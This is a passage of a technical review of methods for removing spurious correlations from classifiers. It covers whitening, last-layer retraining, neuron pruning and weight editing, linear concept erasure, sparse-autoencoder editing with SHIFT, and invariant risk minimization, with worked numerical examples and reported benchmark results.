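Whitening changes the scale of the last layer's features rather than balancing its training data, and it requires no group labels, even for tuning. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a linear classifier tends to favor features that vary a lot.

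Suppose that s varies five times as widely as c. To move the score by the same amount, s needs only a fifth of the weight that c needs, and a penalty on squared weights is then 25 times smaller. In general, an L2 penalty of strength τ equals

τ × Σ vₖ²/λₖ

where the sum runs over the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary, λₖ is the variance along direction k, and vₖ is the change in the score for a move of one standard deviation along it. The lower the variance, the more it costs to use a direction. The preference persists without a penalty. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest squared weights for a given margin.

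Whitening rotates the features onto these uncorrelated directions and divides each by its standard deviation. This makes every λₖ equal to one, so the penalty applies equally to every direction. Rescaling each feature separately, as DFR does, doesn't achieve this because it leaves the correlations in place. For example, if 100 units all track the background perfectly and each has a variance of one, their shared direction still has a variance of 100.

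Holstege and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which the core feature almost determined the label. The spurious feature had five times the core feature's scale and matched the label 90% of the time, and there were many noise features. An ordinary classifier relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect in every group when there were fewer noise features than the 1,000 training examples. With more noise features, it was still far better than the ordinary classifier's.

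Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the features of a ResNet-50 before refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unchanged, and by 23.6 points compared with rescaling each feature separately. Their validation set was as skewed as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 images, so balanced data did not inflate the result. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding it to DFR or AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on the other two datasets.

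The method assumes that the spurious feature is the one with high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for the negation words in MultiNLI. Whitening also cannot correct a preference for the spurious feature when that feature is the better predictor of the label. In the numerical example, with plenty of data and no penalty, rescaling the features does not change the best score, and s keeps its larger weight.

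### How far a new last layer can go on ImageNet

Each benchmark above has a single known spurious feature and only two or three classes. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are known to rely on backgrounds and textures.

For backgrounds, the test images came from nine broad classes, with the objects pasted onto random backgrounds. A last layer fitted to ordinary images chose the class of the background instead of the object in 14.8% of cases. Refitting it on images with random backgrounds reduced this to 11.2%, so about three quarters of these errors remained. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%.

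The texture test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on stylized ImageNet, where an image-editing network has replaced the original textures, and compared the result with networks trained from scratch on the same images. The original network had a shape bias of 21.4% and an ImageNet accuracy of 76.0%.

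| Training images | Shape bias, new last layer | Shape bias, trained from scratch | ImageNet accuracy, new last layer | ImageNet accuracy, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized only | 34.0% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 60.3% |
| Stylized and ordinary | 30.6% | 34.7% | 74.5% | 74.6% |

On the mixture of ordinary and stylized images, retraining only the last layer came close to full retraining. A network trained from scratch on the mixture also remained biased towards texture, because it could still use texture to classify the ordinary images. On stylized images alone, full retraining raised shape bias by 60 points, while retraining the last layer raised it by less than 13. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, since the last layer was trained on over a million stylized images. The original feature extractor probably computes too little about shape for any linear layer to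 rely on it that heavily.

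## Can switching off selected neurons remove a shortcut?

Last-layer retraining gives every feature a new weight, whereas neuron selection switches off only the neurons that seem most strongly tied to the spurious feature. In a Waterbirds model, some neurons respond to both the background and the bird. If each neuron responded to only one of them, switching off the background neurons would be enough to remove the shortcut.

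### Spurious, core and mixed neurons

DFR already switches off many neurons, because its L1 penalty sets their weights to zero. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR set 65% of a ResNet-50's last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC, a set of skin images to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images in ISIC show a colored patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so the patch is a spurious feature.

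The researchers then plotted activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a neuron responds to. In these maps, some neurons that DFR had switched off responded to patches or image edges and hardly at all to the lesion, while some with large weights responded only to the lesion. But DFR had also kept mixed neurons, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues give examples of each type rather than counts, and they warn that activation maps can be inaccurate, so it is unclear how common mixed neurons are.

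Inspecting maps by eye is slow, and other methods compute a score instead. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) counts a neuron as a shortcut neuron if it contributes more than the median neuron to the real-or-fake decision and is also among the most sensitive to the forgery method. Even with a good score, switching off a neuron that encodes both the shortcut and the core feature removes information about both.

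### Two mixed neurons

To see the problem, suppose the feature extractor in the numerical example outputs a = c + s and b = c − s instead of c and s. Standard training gives the same score as before, now written as 2.571a − 0.374b. The table shows the results of deleting one neuron or refitting both weights on group-balanced data. A score of zero counts as correct half the time.

| | Score | Accuracy where s matches y | Accuracy where s contradicts y |
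|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.197c + 2.944s | 100% | 0% |
| a deleted | 0.374(s − c) | 55% | 5% |
| b deleted | 2.571(c + s) | 95% | 45% |
| Both refitted | 2.197c | 90% | 90% |

Neither deletion recovers c. Without a, the model's prediction still matches s when the features disagree, and it makes no prediction when they agree. Without b, it makes no prediction when they disagree. Refitting the last layer after a deletion would not help, because the last layer can only scale the remaining neuron up or down. Refitting with both neurons present gives each a weight of 1.099, so s cancels out.

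Deletion is therefore enough when the neurons that carry the spurious feature carry little else of use, and the other neurons carry little of the spurious feature. In the original version of the example, deleting s leaves 2.197c, which needs no refit. Reweighting is needed when the core feature is available only from neurons that also carry the spurious feature, and it works if those neurons mix the two features in different proportions. If every neuron carried c + s, no weights could separate c from s.

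### Finding neurons through the model's mistakes

NeuronTune, which Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) introduced in *NeuronTune*, looks for neurons that are unusually active when the model is wrong. For neuron i and class y, its score is

δᵢ(y) = median |activation| on misclassified examples of y − median |activation| on correctly classified examples of y

A neuron that responds to water, for example, will tend to be active on the landbirds that a model mistakes for waterbirds and inactive on the others, so its score for landbirds is positive. The method works as follows:

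1. Run held-out examples with class labels through the network and compute the scores.
2. Set to zero every neuron that has a positive score for at least one class.
3. Refit the last layer on the remaining neurons, using class-balanced batches of training data.
4. Repeat these steps and keep the version with the largest sum of |δᵢ(y)| over all neurons and classes, which indicates how clearly the scores separate the neurons.

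Zheng and colleagues also ran the refit without switching off any neurons. The worst-group accuracies were:

| | Standard training | Refit only | NeuronTune | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 81.8% |

Switching off neurons added 29 points on CelebA but less than one on CivilComments, where class balancing accounts for nearly all of the gain. DFR has the advantage of refitting on held-out data. When NeuronTune used half of the validation set for scoring and the other half for refitting, it reached 87.3% on CelebA, about the same as DFR, without the group labels that DFR needs.

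The neurons have to be switched off completely. Multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by values from 0.2 to 0.8 left worst-group accuracy on CelebA between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 73.0% without suppression. The refit can undo partial suppression, because a neuron at a fifth of its strength has the same effect as before if its weight is five times as large.

NeuronTune would fail on the two mixed neurons, a and b. The original model is wrong exactly when s contradicts y. In 90% of those cases, c is right and therefore disagrees with s, which makes b +2 or −2 and a zero. When the model is right, usually a is +2 or −2 and b is zero. NeuronTune would therefore switch off b and keep a, which gives 45% accuracy in the worst group.

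The theory behind the method has a similar limit. Zheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that NeuronTune brings the weights closer to those of an unbiased model. The proof assumes that each neuron responds about equally to the core and the spurious feature, as neuron a does. The weight on the spurious feature then stays the same, while the weight on the core feature rises until the two are about equal. In a minority example, the two features' contributions would roughly cancel, leaving an average score near zero. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement but not the removal of the shortcut. The benchmark results are much better than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that many neurons in those networks are less mixed than the proof assumes.

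### Extracting a subnetwork

PruSC, introduced in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), removes individual connections instead of whole neurons. It relies on the observation that a network with a shortcut tends to place examples with the same spurious feature close together. When the researchers sorted the features of CelebA images into eight clusters, 97.3% of the images matched the majority gender of their cluster, although the network had been trained only to classify hair color.

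PruSC uses these clusters in place of group labels:

1. Cluster the training examples by their last-layer features. Build a class-balanced subset, about a tenth of the training data, that includes the examples whose class is rare in their cluster. A blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men would be one.
2. Freeze all the weights and learn a mask that decides which of them to keep. The mask minimizes L_CE + αΣπᵢ + βL_con. L_CE is the usual classification loss, and πᵢ reflects how likely weight i is to stay, so the second term favors removing weights. The contrastive loss L_con is low when examples of the same class from different clusters have similar features and examples from the same cluster have different ones.
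3. Remove about half of the weights and fine-tune the rest on the subset for a few epochs.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, from 34.4% to 75.1% on ISIC and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. The ISIC result is notable because the training data contained no malignant images with a patch, the group on which the original model did worst. (The researchers made test images for it by adding patches.)

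Le and colleagues conclude that a network with a shortcut contains a subnetwork that uses only the core features. Their ablation on CelebA gives this little support. The mask alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%, below the original network's roughly 50%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same subset without a mask gave 78.9%, and combining the two gave 89.6%. The mask therefore makes fine-tuning more effective but does not correct the network by itself. PruSC is also not purely post-hoc, because fine-tuning changes the feature extractor.

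PruSC has the advantage of not targeting one known spurious feature. Beards are rare among blond people in CelebA, and the original network recognised only 42.3% of blond people with beards as blond. DFR, balanced for gender, raised this to 78.0%, and PruSC raised it to 92.1%. But PruSC did not help with every attribute. When the groups were defined by age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

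A mask may work without fine-tuning, given labels for the spurious feature. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) train a second classifier to predict the spurious feature from the network's internal features, then learn which whole neurons to remove so that this classifier does badly while the main one still does well. They report that the resulting networks are competitive with those produced by other methods, even with the remaining weights unchanged. But the method needs these labels for every training example.

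### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change even less of the network in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*. They edit one last-layer weight per class, treating the spurious feature as if it were a class the model should forget.

To find the weight, they copy the model, give the copy a new last layer and train that layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background. They then score each connection in the copy by multiplying its total activation on examples with the feature, its total gradient on the same examples, and a factor that favors connections whose activations are concentrated in few classes. In the original model, they replace the weight wⱼ of the highest-scoring connection with

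wⱼ′ = −(Σw² + 1) / wⱼ

where the sum runs over the other weights for the same class. This puts the new decision boundary at right angles to the old one. The full change is usually too strong, so the weight they actually use is r × wⱼ′ + (1 − r) × wⱼ, with r between 0 and 1.

The new weight wⱼ′ has the opposite sign to the old one, so the edit can do more than switch a connection off. With mixed neurons, this means a single edit can correct the score completely, but only with the right neuron and the right strength. In the example with a and b, raising the weight on b from −0.374 to 2.571, the value the formula gives at r = 0.14, turns the score into 5.141c. No new weight on a would give a complete correction.

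Hakemi and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. They attribute the weaker result on CelebA to more entangled features. In another test, they tried to make a classifier of odd and even digits forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares most of its features with 8.

### Features lost before the last layer

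If the last layer's inputs no longer contain the core feature, an earlier layer may still have it. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shallow layers contribute to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) select features from all layers. They join the outputs of every layer into one vector and fit a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data. A group lasso penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They keep the features with the largest weights and train a new classifier on those, again with balanced groups.

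| | DFR | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell. The new method also has more settings, which Hameed and colleagues tuned further, so some of the gain on CelebA may come from tuning. Most of the selected features still came from late layers. More came from early layers when the researchers selected features on unbalanced data, perhaps because those layers contain strong spurious features. Balanced data is therefore more important when the method can select features from more layers.

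### Do these methods avoid the need for disambiguating data?

NeuronTune, PruSC and the single-weight edit are all presented as working without group labels, but a method can train without group labels and still use them to choose its settings. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raises this objection to methods that look for minority examples early in training, since researchers usually pick the epoch with group-labelled validation data. Le and colleagues point out that SELF, the selective finetuning method described above, also used a small group-labelled set to select models, although their results tables list it as needing no group labels.

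The single-weight edit fails this check. Hakemi and colleagues choose r by a search that stops when average accuracy falls too far or a different group becomes the worst. The search requires group labels to measure each group's accuracy, yet their comparison lists the method as using none. They also need to know the spurious feature and have examples labelled for it. For CelebA, they trained the copy on 202,599 images with gender labels. That is the combined size of the training, validation and test sets, so the test images were apparently included.

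NeuronTune does better, and it selects models by its own scores. Zheng and colleagues also compared it with AFR when both were tuned by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. On CelebA, AFR dropped from 82.0% to 68.7%, while NeuronTune stayed at 83.0%. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose the learning rates and numbers of epochs, which differ between datasets.

However, NeuronTune still needs examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label, even if nobody has to label the groups. It scores neurons using the network's mistakes on held-out data, and a shortcut causes mistakes only on such examples. When the researchers computed the scores on the training data, which the network had largely memorized, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so it contains many examples that contradict the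 shortcut. CelebA is the fairer test, because men make up about 6% of the blond people in both its training and validation sets.

PruSC takes its examples from the training set, so it does not benefit from the Waterbirds validation set. Le and colleagues state that they used no group labels for tuning, but their choices of eight clusters and about 50% pruning match values that worked well in their analysis of worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The results on the other two datasets are therefore safer evidence. On Waterbirds, PruSC's 82.5% is close to the 80.8% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, whose method also uses no group labels at any stage. Both are well below NeuronTune, which leads PruSC by about ten points. Much of NeuronTune's lead on this dataset may therefore come from the balanced validation set.

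## Can a shortcut be edited out of a model's internal features?

Each of the two mixed neurons, a = c + s and b = c − s, carries both features, so the model can be corrected by removing a direction but not by deleting either neuron. Raising s by one raises a by one and lowers b by one, so s lies along the unit vector v = (1, −1)/√2. Subtracting the component along v turns the activations (c + s, c − s) into (c, c). The unchanged last layer then gives 2.571c − 0.374c = 2.197c, the same score as DFR.

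Feature editing can separate features that share neurons if the researcher knows the right direction. In a real network, the researcher has to estimate that direction from data, which causes most of the difficulties.

### Estimating a direction and removing it

Linear erasure replaces the activations z with (I − VVᵀ)z, where the columns of the matrix V are orthonormal directions that carry the spurious feature. Applying this just before the last layer is equivalent to editing that layer's weights. For a single direction v, replacing the weights w with w − v(v·w) gives exactly the same scores.

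*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes several ways to find the directions to remove. The simplest subtracts the average activations of examples without the spurious feature from the average of those with it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the spurious feature from the activations. It projects out the probe's weight vector, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until probes can no longer predict the feature.

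LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) looks for the smallest edit, measured by average squared distance, after which no feature has any covariance with the spurious label. A linear classifier trained to predict that label then achieves no lower loss than one that ignores the features. For features with a mean of zero, the solution is to multiply them by

P = W⁺UUᵀW

where W whitens the features, the columns of U span the whitened directions that are uncorrelated with the spurious label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

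In the original numerical example, where the features are simply (c, s), the true direction of s is (0, 1), and removing it leaves c intact. The training data suggest a different direction. When s is +1, y is usually +1 as well, so c averages 0.72. When s is −1, c averages −0.72. The difference between the two averages is (1.44, 2), which points partly along c. With the last layer unchanged, the scores are:

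| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.197c + 2.944s |
| Remove the true direction (0, 1) | 2.197c |
| Remove the estimated direction (1.44, 2) | 0.05(c − 0.72s) |
| LEACE | 2.197(c − 0.72s) |

Removing the estimated direction takes away about 98% of the weight on c. The edited model still follows c, because c outweighs 0.72s, so it reaches 90% accuracy in every group. But it gives its answers probabilities of only 50% to 52%, and a small change in the original model would reverse those answers. If the original weight on s had been above 3.05 instead of 2.944, the edited model would have contradicted c every time and been right in only 10% of cases.

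LEACE does better here. It deletes s and subtracts from c the part that s predicts, so c keeps its full weight. But the subtraction gives s a negative weight, so the model is less confident when the two features agree (65%) than when they conflict (98%). In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) saw a similar overcorrection on Waterbirds. After erasure with INLP, LEACE or a related method, classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. In one image, a classifier edited with INLP used the water background as evidence for a landbird.

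LEACE also doesn't stop nonlinear classifiers from using the spurious feature. In the example, a nonlinear classifier can still determine s exactly from c − 0.72s. A value of 0.28 means that both features are +1, and 1.72 means that c is +1 and s is −1. This is harmless if the edit comes just before a linear last layer, but if it comes earlier in the network, later layers could recover the spurious feature.

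### The critique of probe-based erasure

A probe for a spurious feature can also use the core feature, even when the network represents the spurious feature so clearly that using both adds no accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved this for maximum-margin probes when the core feature matches the spurious one in the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary.

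INLP can make a classifier rely on a spurious feature it had previously ignored, as an example with four points shows. Let each point be (m, p), where m is the core feature and p is the spurious one. Suppose the examples with the spurious cue lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and those without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Using p alone separates the two groups perfectly with a margin of 1, but weighting m and p equally increases the margin to √2, so maximum-margin training learns this mixed direction. When INLP projects it out, the first coordinate changes from m to (m − p)/2. A classifier that had used only the core feature now relies equally on the spurious one, with the opposite sign. A second projection could remove what remains of both features.

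Kumar and colleagues tested this on text models by applying INLP to classifiers that had no shortcut to learn, because each was trained only on examples with the same value of the cue. Erasure should have left their accuracy unchanged. But on MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever the cue and the label were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two datasets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the cue, it fell below 60%.

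Stopping erasure early can leave a model more sensitive to the shortcut than it was before. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the cue, one classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds of INLP. Such a drop is a common signal to stop, but at that point changing the cue shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. These results also undermine a popular test for shortcuts, in which researchers erase a feature and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it.

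Retraining against a probe did not remove the shortcut either. Kumar and colleagues trained whole networks to do the main task while making a probe for the cue fail. This only partly reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI and made no significant difference on the tweets. A probe can predict the cue fairly well from the core feature even when the network ignores the cue, so the probe's accuracy does not reliably show whether the cue is gone.

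### Protecting the core feature

Holstege and Wouters proposed joint subspace estimation (JSE) in 2023. It uses labels for the core feature as well as the spurious one, and jointly trains a probe for each label, requiring the two weight vectors to be orthogonal. It then removes the core direction from a working copy of the activations and repeats the process until no core directions are left, so that the remaining spurious direction contains as little of the core feature as possible. A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the spurious label better than chance and better than it predicts the core label. Finally, JSE projects the spurious directions out of the original activations and refits the last layer.

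On Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE gave higher worst-group accuracy than INLP and LEACE, especially when the spurious correlation was strong. On MultiNLI, where exclamation marks were the spurious cue, it did about as well as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the text model's representations of the two features overlapped, which would violate the assumption that they lie at right angles. In a version of the test with classifiers that needed no correction, JSE was the only method that left their accuracy intact.

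A later method, SPLICE, adds to LEACE the condition that the edit must preserve the covariance between the features and the core label. In the numerical example, this turns the score into 29.0(c − 0.72s). The predictions are the same as with LEACE, but the model is far more confident in them because SPLICE scales up the remaining signal without recovering any of the core feature.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if the last layer is refitted without a penalty, all methods that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore improve on the other methods only when the refit includes a penalty or the last layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. They report that it outperformed earlier methods in such cases on tests of gender bias in text.

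Better data would improve the estimate. If all four groups were equally common, c would average zero for both values of s, and the difference between the averages would be exactly (0, 2). But anyone with such data could also use DFR, which does not need to identify a direction. Erasure is more useful when refitting is impractical or when the edit has to happen in an earlier layer.

When a shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, its direction can't be estimated separately from the label's. Among the male professors and female nurses in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the average difference between men and women is the same as the average difference between professors and nurses. Erasing that difference with LEACE would remove all linear information about profession along with gender.

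### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions without labels for either feature. The idea behind them is that a language model represents many more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons and uses each neuron for many properties. An SAE is a second network that tries to undo this by writing the activations x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

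Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, or feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active it is on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is what the SAE does not reconstruct. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λΣ|fᵢ(x)|, a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one input.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, which introduced SHIFT, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 64 times the 512 numbers in an activation vector. The training data was about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. Gender and profession vary separately in such text, which may be why the SAEs could learn separate features for them.

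SAE features are also easier to interpret than neurons. Machine learning researchers rated the important features in the biography classifier 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the important neurons. People outside the field might find the features harder to understand.

### SHIFT, step by step

SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming) asks a person to decide which features a classifier should use. The researchers started with a linear classifier that predicted profession from Pythia-70M's activations, trained on the male professors and female nurses. They then applied four steps:

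1. Estimate how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the loss on the training examples. The estimate multiplies the change in the feature by the gradient of the loss, averaged over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. The features with the largest effects form a circuit, which here contained 67.
2. Inspect each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most without it. A person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of them responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. A feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse" stayed.
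3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, refit the linear classifier on the original training set. The language model itself stays frozen.

The table gives results on the balanced set of biographies. In the gender column, 50% is ideal.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
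| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then refit | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On the worst group, SHIFT came within three points of training on balanced data. It did so without disambiguating labels, relying instead on a person's judgement about what should matter for the task.

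The refit used data in which gender still predicted profession perfectly, so the new classifier should have relied on gender again if much usable information about it had remained. Instead, its output matched gender in only 52.0% of cases.

Selecting features by human judgement also worked better than selecting them with balanced labels. Both selections removed 55 features and gave the same average accuracy, but accuracy in the worst group was 13 points higher with the human selection. An automatic ranking by effect on gender predictions may also remove features that matter for profession. The researchers couldn't select neurons by hand because almost none of the neurons made sense to them.

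This case suited human judgement because gender is easy to recognise in text and 67 features are few enough to inspect by hand. A person might not recognise a subtler shortcut, and people might disagree about whether a feature is relevant.

### When the SAE lacks the right feature

SHIFT can remove a shortcut only if the SAE has features for it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by keeping only an eighth of the features in each SAE for Pythia-70M. Worst-group accuracy on the same biographies was 48.6% after the edit and 57.1% after refitting the classifier. The refitted classifier's predictions still matched gender in 68.8% of cases, so the edit had left much of the shortcut in place.

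They also specialized the SAEs by training them further on general text resembling a few example biographies. This largely repaired the reduced SAEs, raising worst-group accuracy to 78.8% before the refit and 88.5% after it. With the full-sized SAEs, specialization gave 88.5% without a refit, compared with 76.0% for ordinary SAEs.

That last comparison probably overstates the benefit of specialized SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the human judge with a ranking based on balanced labels and tuned the number of features to remove. The figures for ordinary SAEs match the original SHIFT results in all three columns, so they appear to come from the human selection of 55 features. The 12.5-point gain may therefore be due to the selection procedure as well as the specialized SAEs. After a refit, the specialized SAEs were only half a point ahead.

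### SHIFT on a larger model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, extended the experiment to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and to product reviews. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the human judge. They measured success as

(A_edited − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is average accuracy on balanced data, for the edited classifier, the original one, and one trained to predict the intended label without the spurious correlation. A score of 1 means that the edit closed the whole gap.

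Editing improved the biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Newer SAE designs did better than the one used in the original experiment, and a single SAE at one layer could be enough. However, the automated judge was only a rough substitute for a person. Even after the researchers refined its instructions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

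The score also doesn't reflect failures in small groups. The original SHIFT result, without the refit, scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The selection based on balanced labels has the same score but much lower worst-group accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a faster version that has no judge and removes the features that contribute most to a probe for the spurious feature. This version became the basis of Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), a benchmark in the standard SAE suite, SAEBench. SCR therefore needs labels for the spurious feature, and it doesn't test whether a person could identify the shortcut without them.

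### Are the benchmarks reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends that researchers stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs. On a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the average SCR score was 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500 removed. Both are far below the 0.86 above, but the scores aren't directly comparable because SHIFT edited SAE features throughout Pythia-70M, while SCR edits only one layer. Scores also varied with the random seed, so a difference between two single runs of less than about 0.03 (for ten features) or 0.09 (for 500) could be noise.

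Chanin also trained four SAEs and tested them at intervals during training. With 500 features removed, scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. When only the usual ten were removed, scores still fell for two of the four SAEs.

A further test used artificial activations built from known features, so the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be measured directly. Across 35 trained SAEs, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores and quality was 0.65 with ten features removed, but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that contained the true features. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for the cue, so removing nine others can only do harm.

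These results mean that a rising SCR score is weak evidence that SAEs are getting better at removing shortcuts. They don't contradict the original SHIFT experiment, which measured worst-group accuracy directly and relied on a person to choose the features.

SHIFT's search for important features could also lead a person to inspect features that are mainly products of the SAE's random seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same model with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A few extremely large activations in models like this make most of the variation lie along one direction. Each SAE builds that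 direction from a different combination of features, and removing any one of them disrupts the combination.

Neither of the SHIFT experiments above seems to have had this problem. The original used SAEs that penalize the size of feature activations, and 95% to 100% of the top features recurred in SAEs of that kind. Gemma-2-2B did not have the problem with any type of SAE. But the problem appeared in seven of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested with TopK, a common newer design that limits the number of active features without penalizing the size of their activations.

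Removing from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction restored most of the agreement between runs. It also made edits work better, though still not well. In one test, the researchers changed five of the top features to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ranking, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 64% of cases with either ranking.

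## Does training for invariance across environments prevent shortcuts?

Unlike the post-hoc corrections above, invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the whole network. It requires only a record of which environment each training example came from. Nobody has to name the spurious feature or label examples for it, because a correlation that is stronger in data from one hospital or country than another is probably spurious.

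*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. In one country 80% of the cows might stand in green pastures, and in another 90%. Researchers normally pool and shuffle such data, which discards the evidence that the pasture is an unreliable cue.

### The same classifier in every environment

IRM looks for features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Suppose the numerical example has two environments. The spurious feature s equals y in 95% of the examples from the first and 85% of those from the second, while the core feature c equals y in 90% of both. The best weights are again log-odds:

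| | Best weight on c | Best weight on s |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2.197 | 2.944 |
| Environment 2 | 2.197 | 1.735 |

If the feature extractor outputs s, alone or together with c, no single last layer is best in both environments. If it outputs only c, a weight of 2.197 is best in both, so only c qualifies. (A feature extractor that always outputs zero also qualifies, which is why IRM minimizes the loss as well.)

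Standard training on equal amounts of data from both environments would not find this solution. In the pooled data, s is right 90% of the time, as often as c, so both features get a weight of 2.197 and the score is zero whenever they disagree. Accuracy is then 45% on examples where s contradicts y.

### From the two-level problem to a penalty

Let Rₖ be the average loss in environment k, e the feature extractor and h the last layer. IRM solves

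minimize Σₖ Rₖ(h∘e), subject to: for every k, no other last layer h′ gives a lower Rₖ(h′∘e).

This is a two-level problem because checking each candidate for e means solving another minimization in every environment. That is impractical for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the problem in two steps.

They first fixed the classifier. A network can compensate for a fixed last layer by changing its features, and they proved that in the linear case the classifier can be a single number, w = 1. The whole network then produces the score f, which w multiplies. They next replaced the constraint with a penalty, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

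minimize Σₖ [Rₖ(f) + λ × gₖ²], where gₖ is the derivative of Rₖ(w × f) with respect to w at w = 1.

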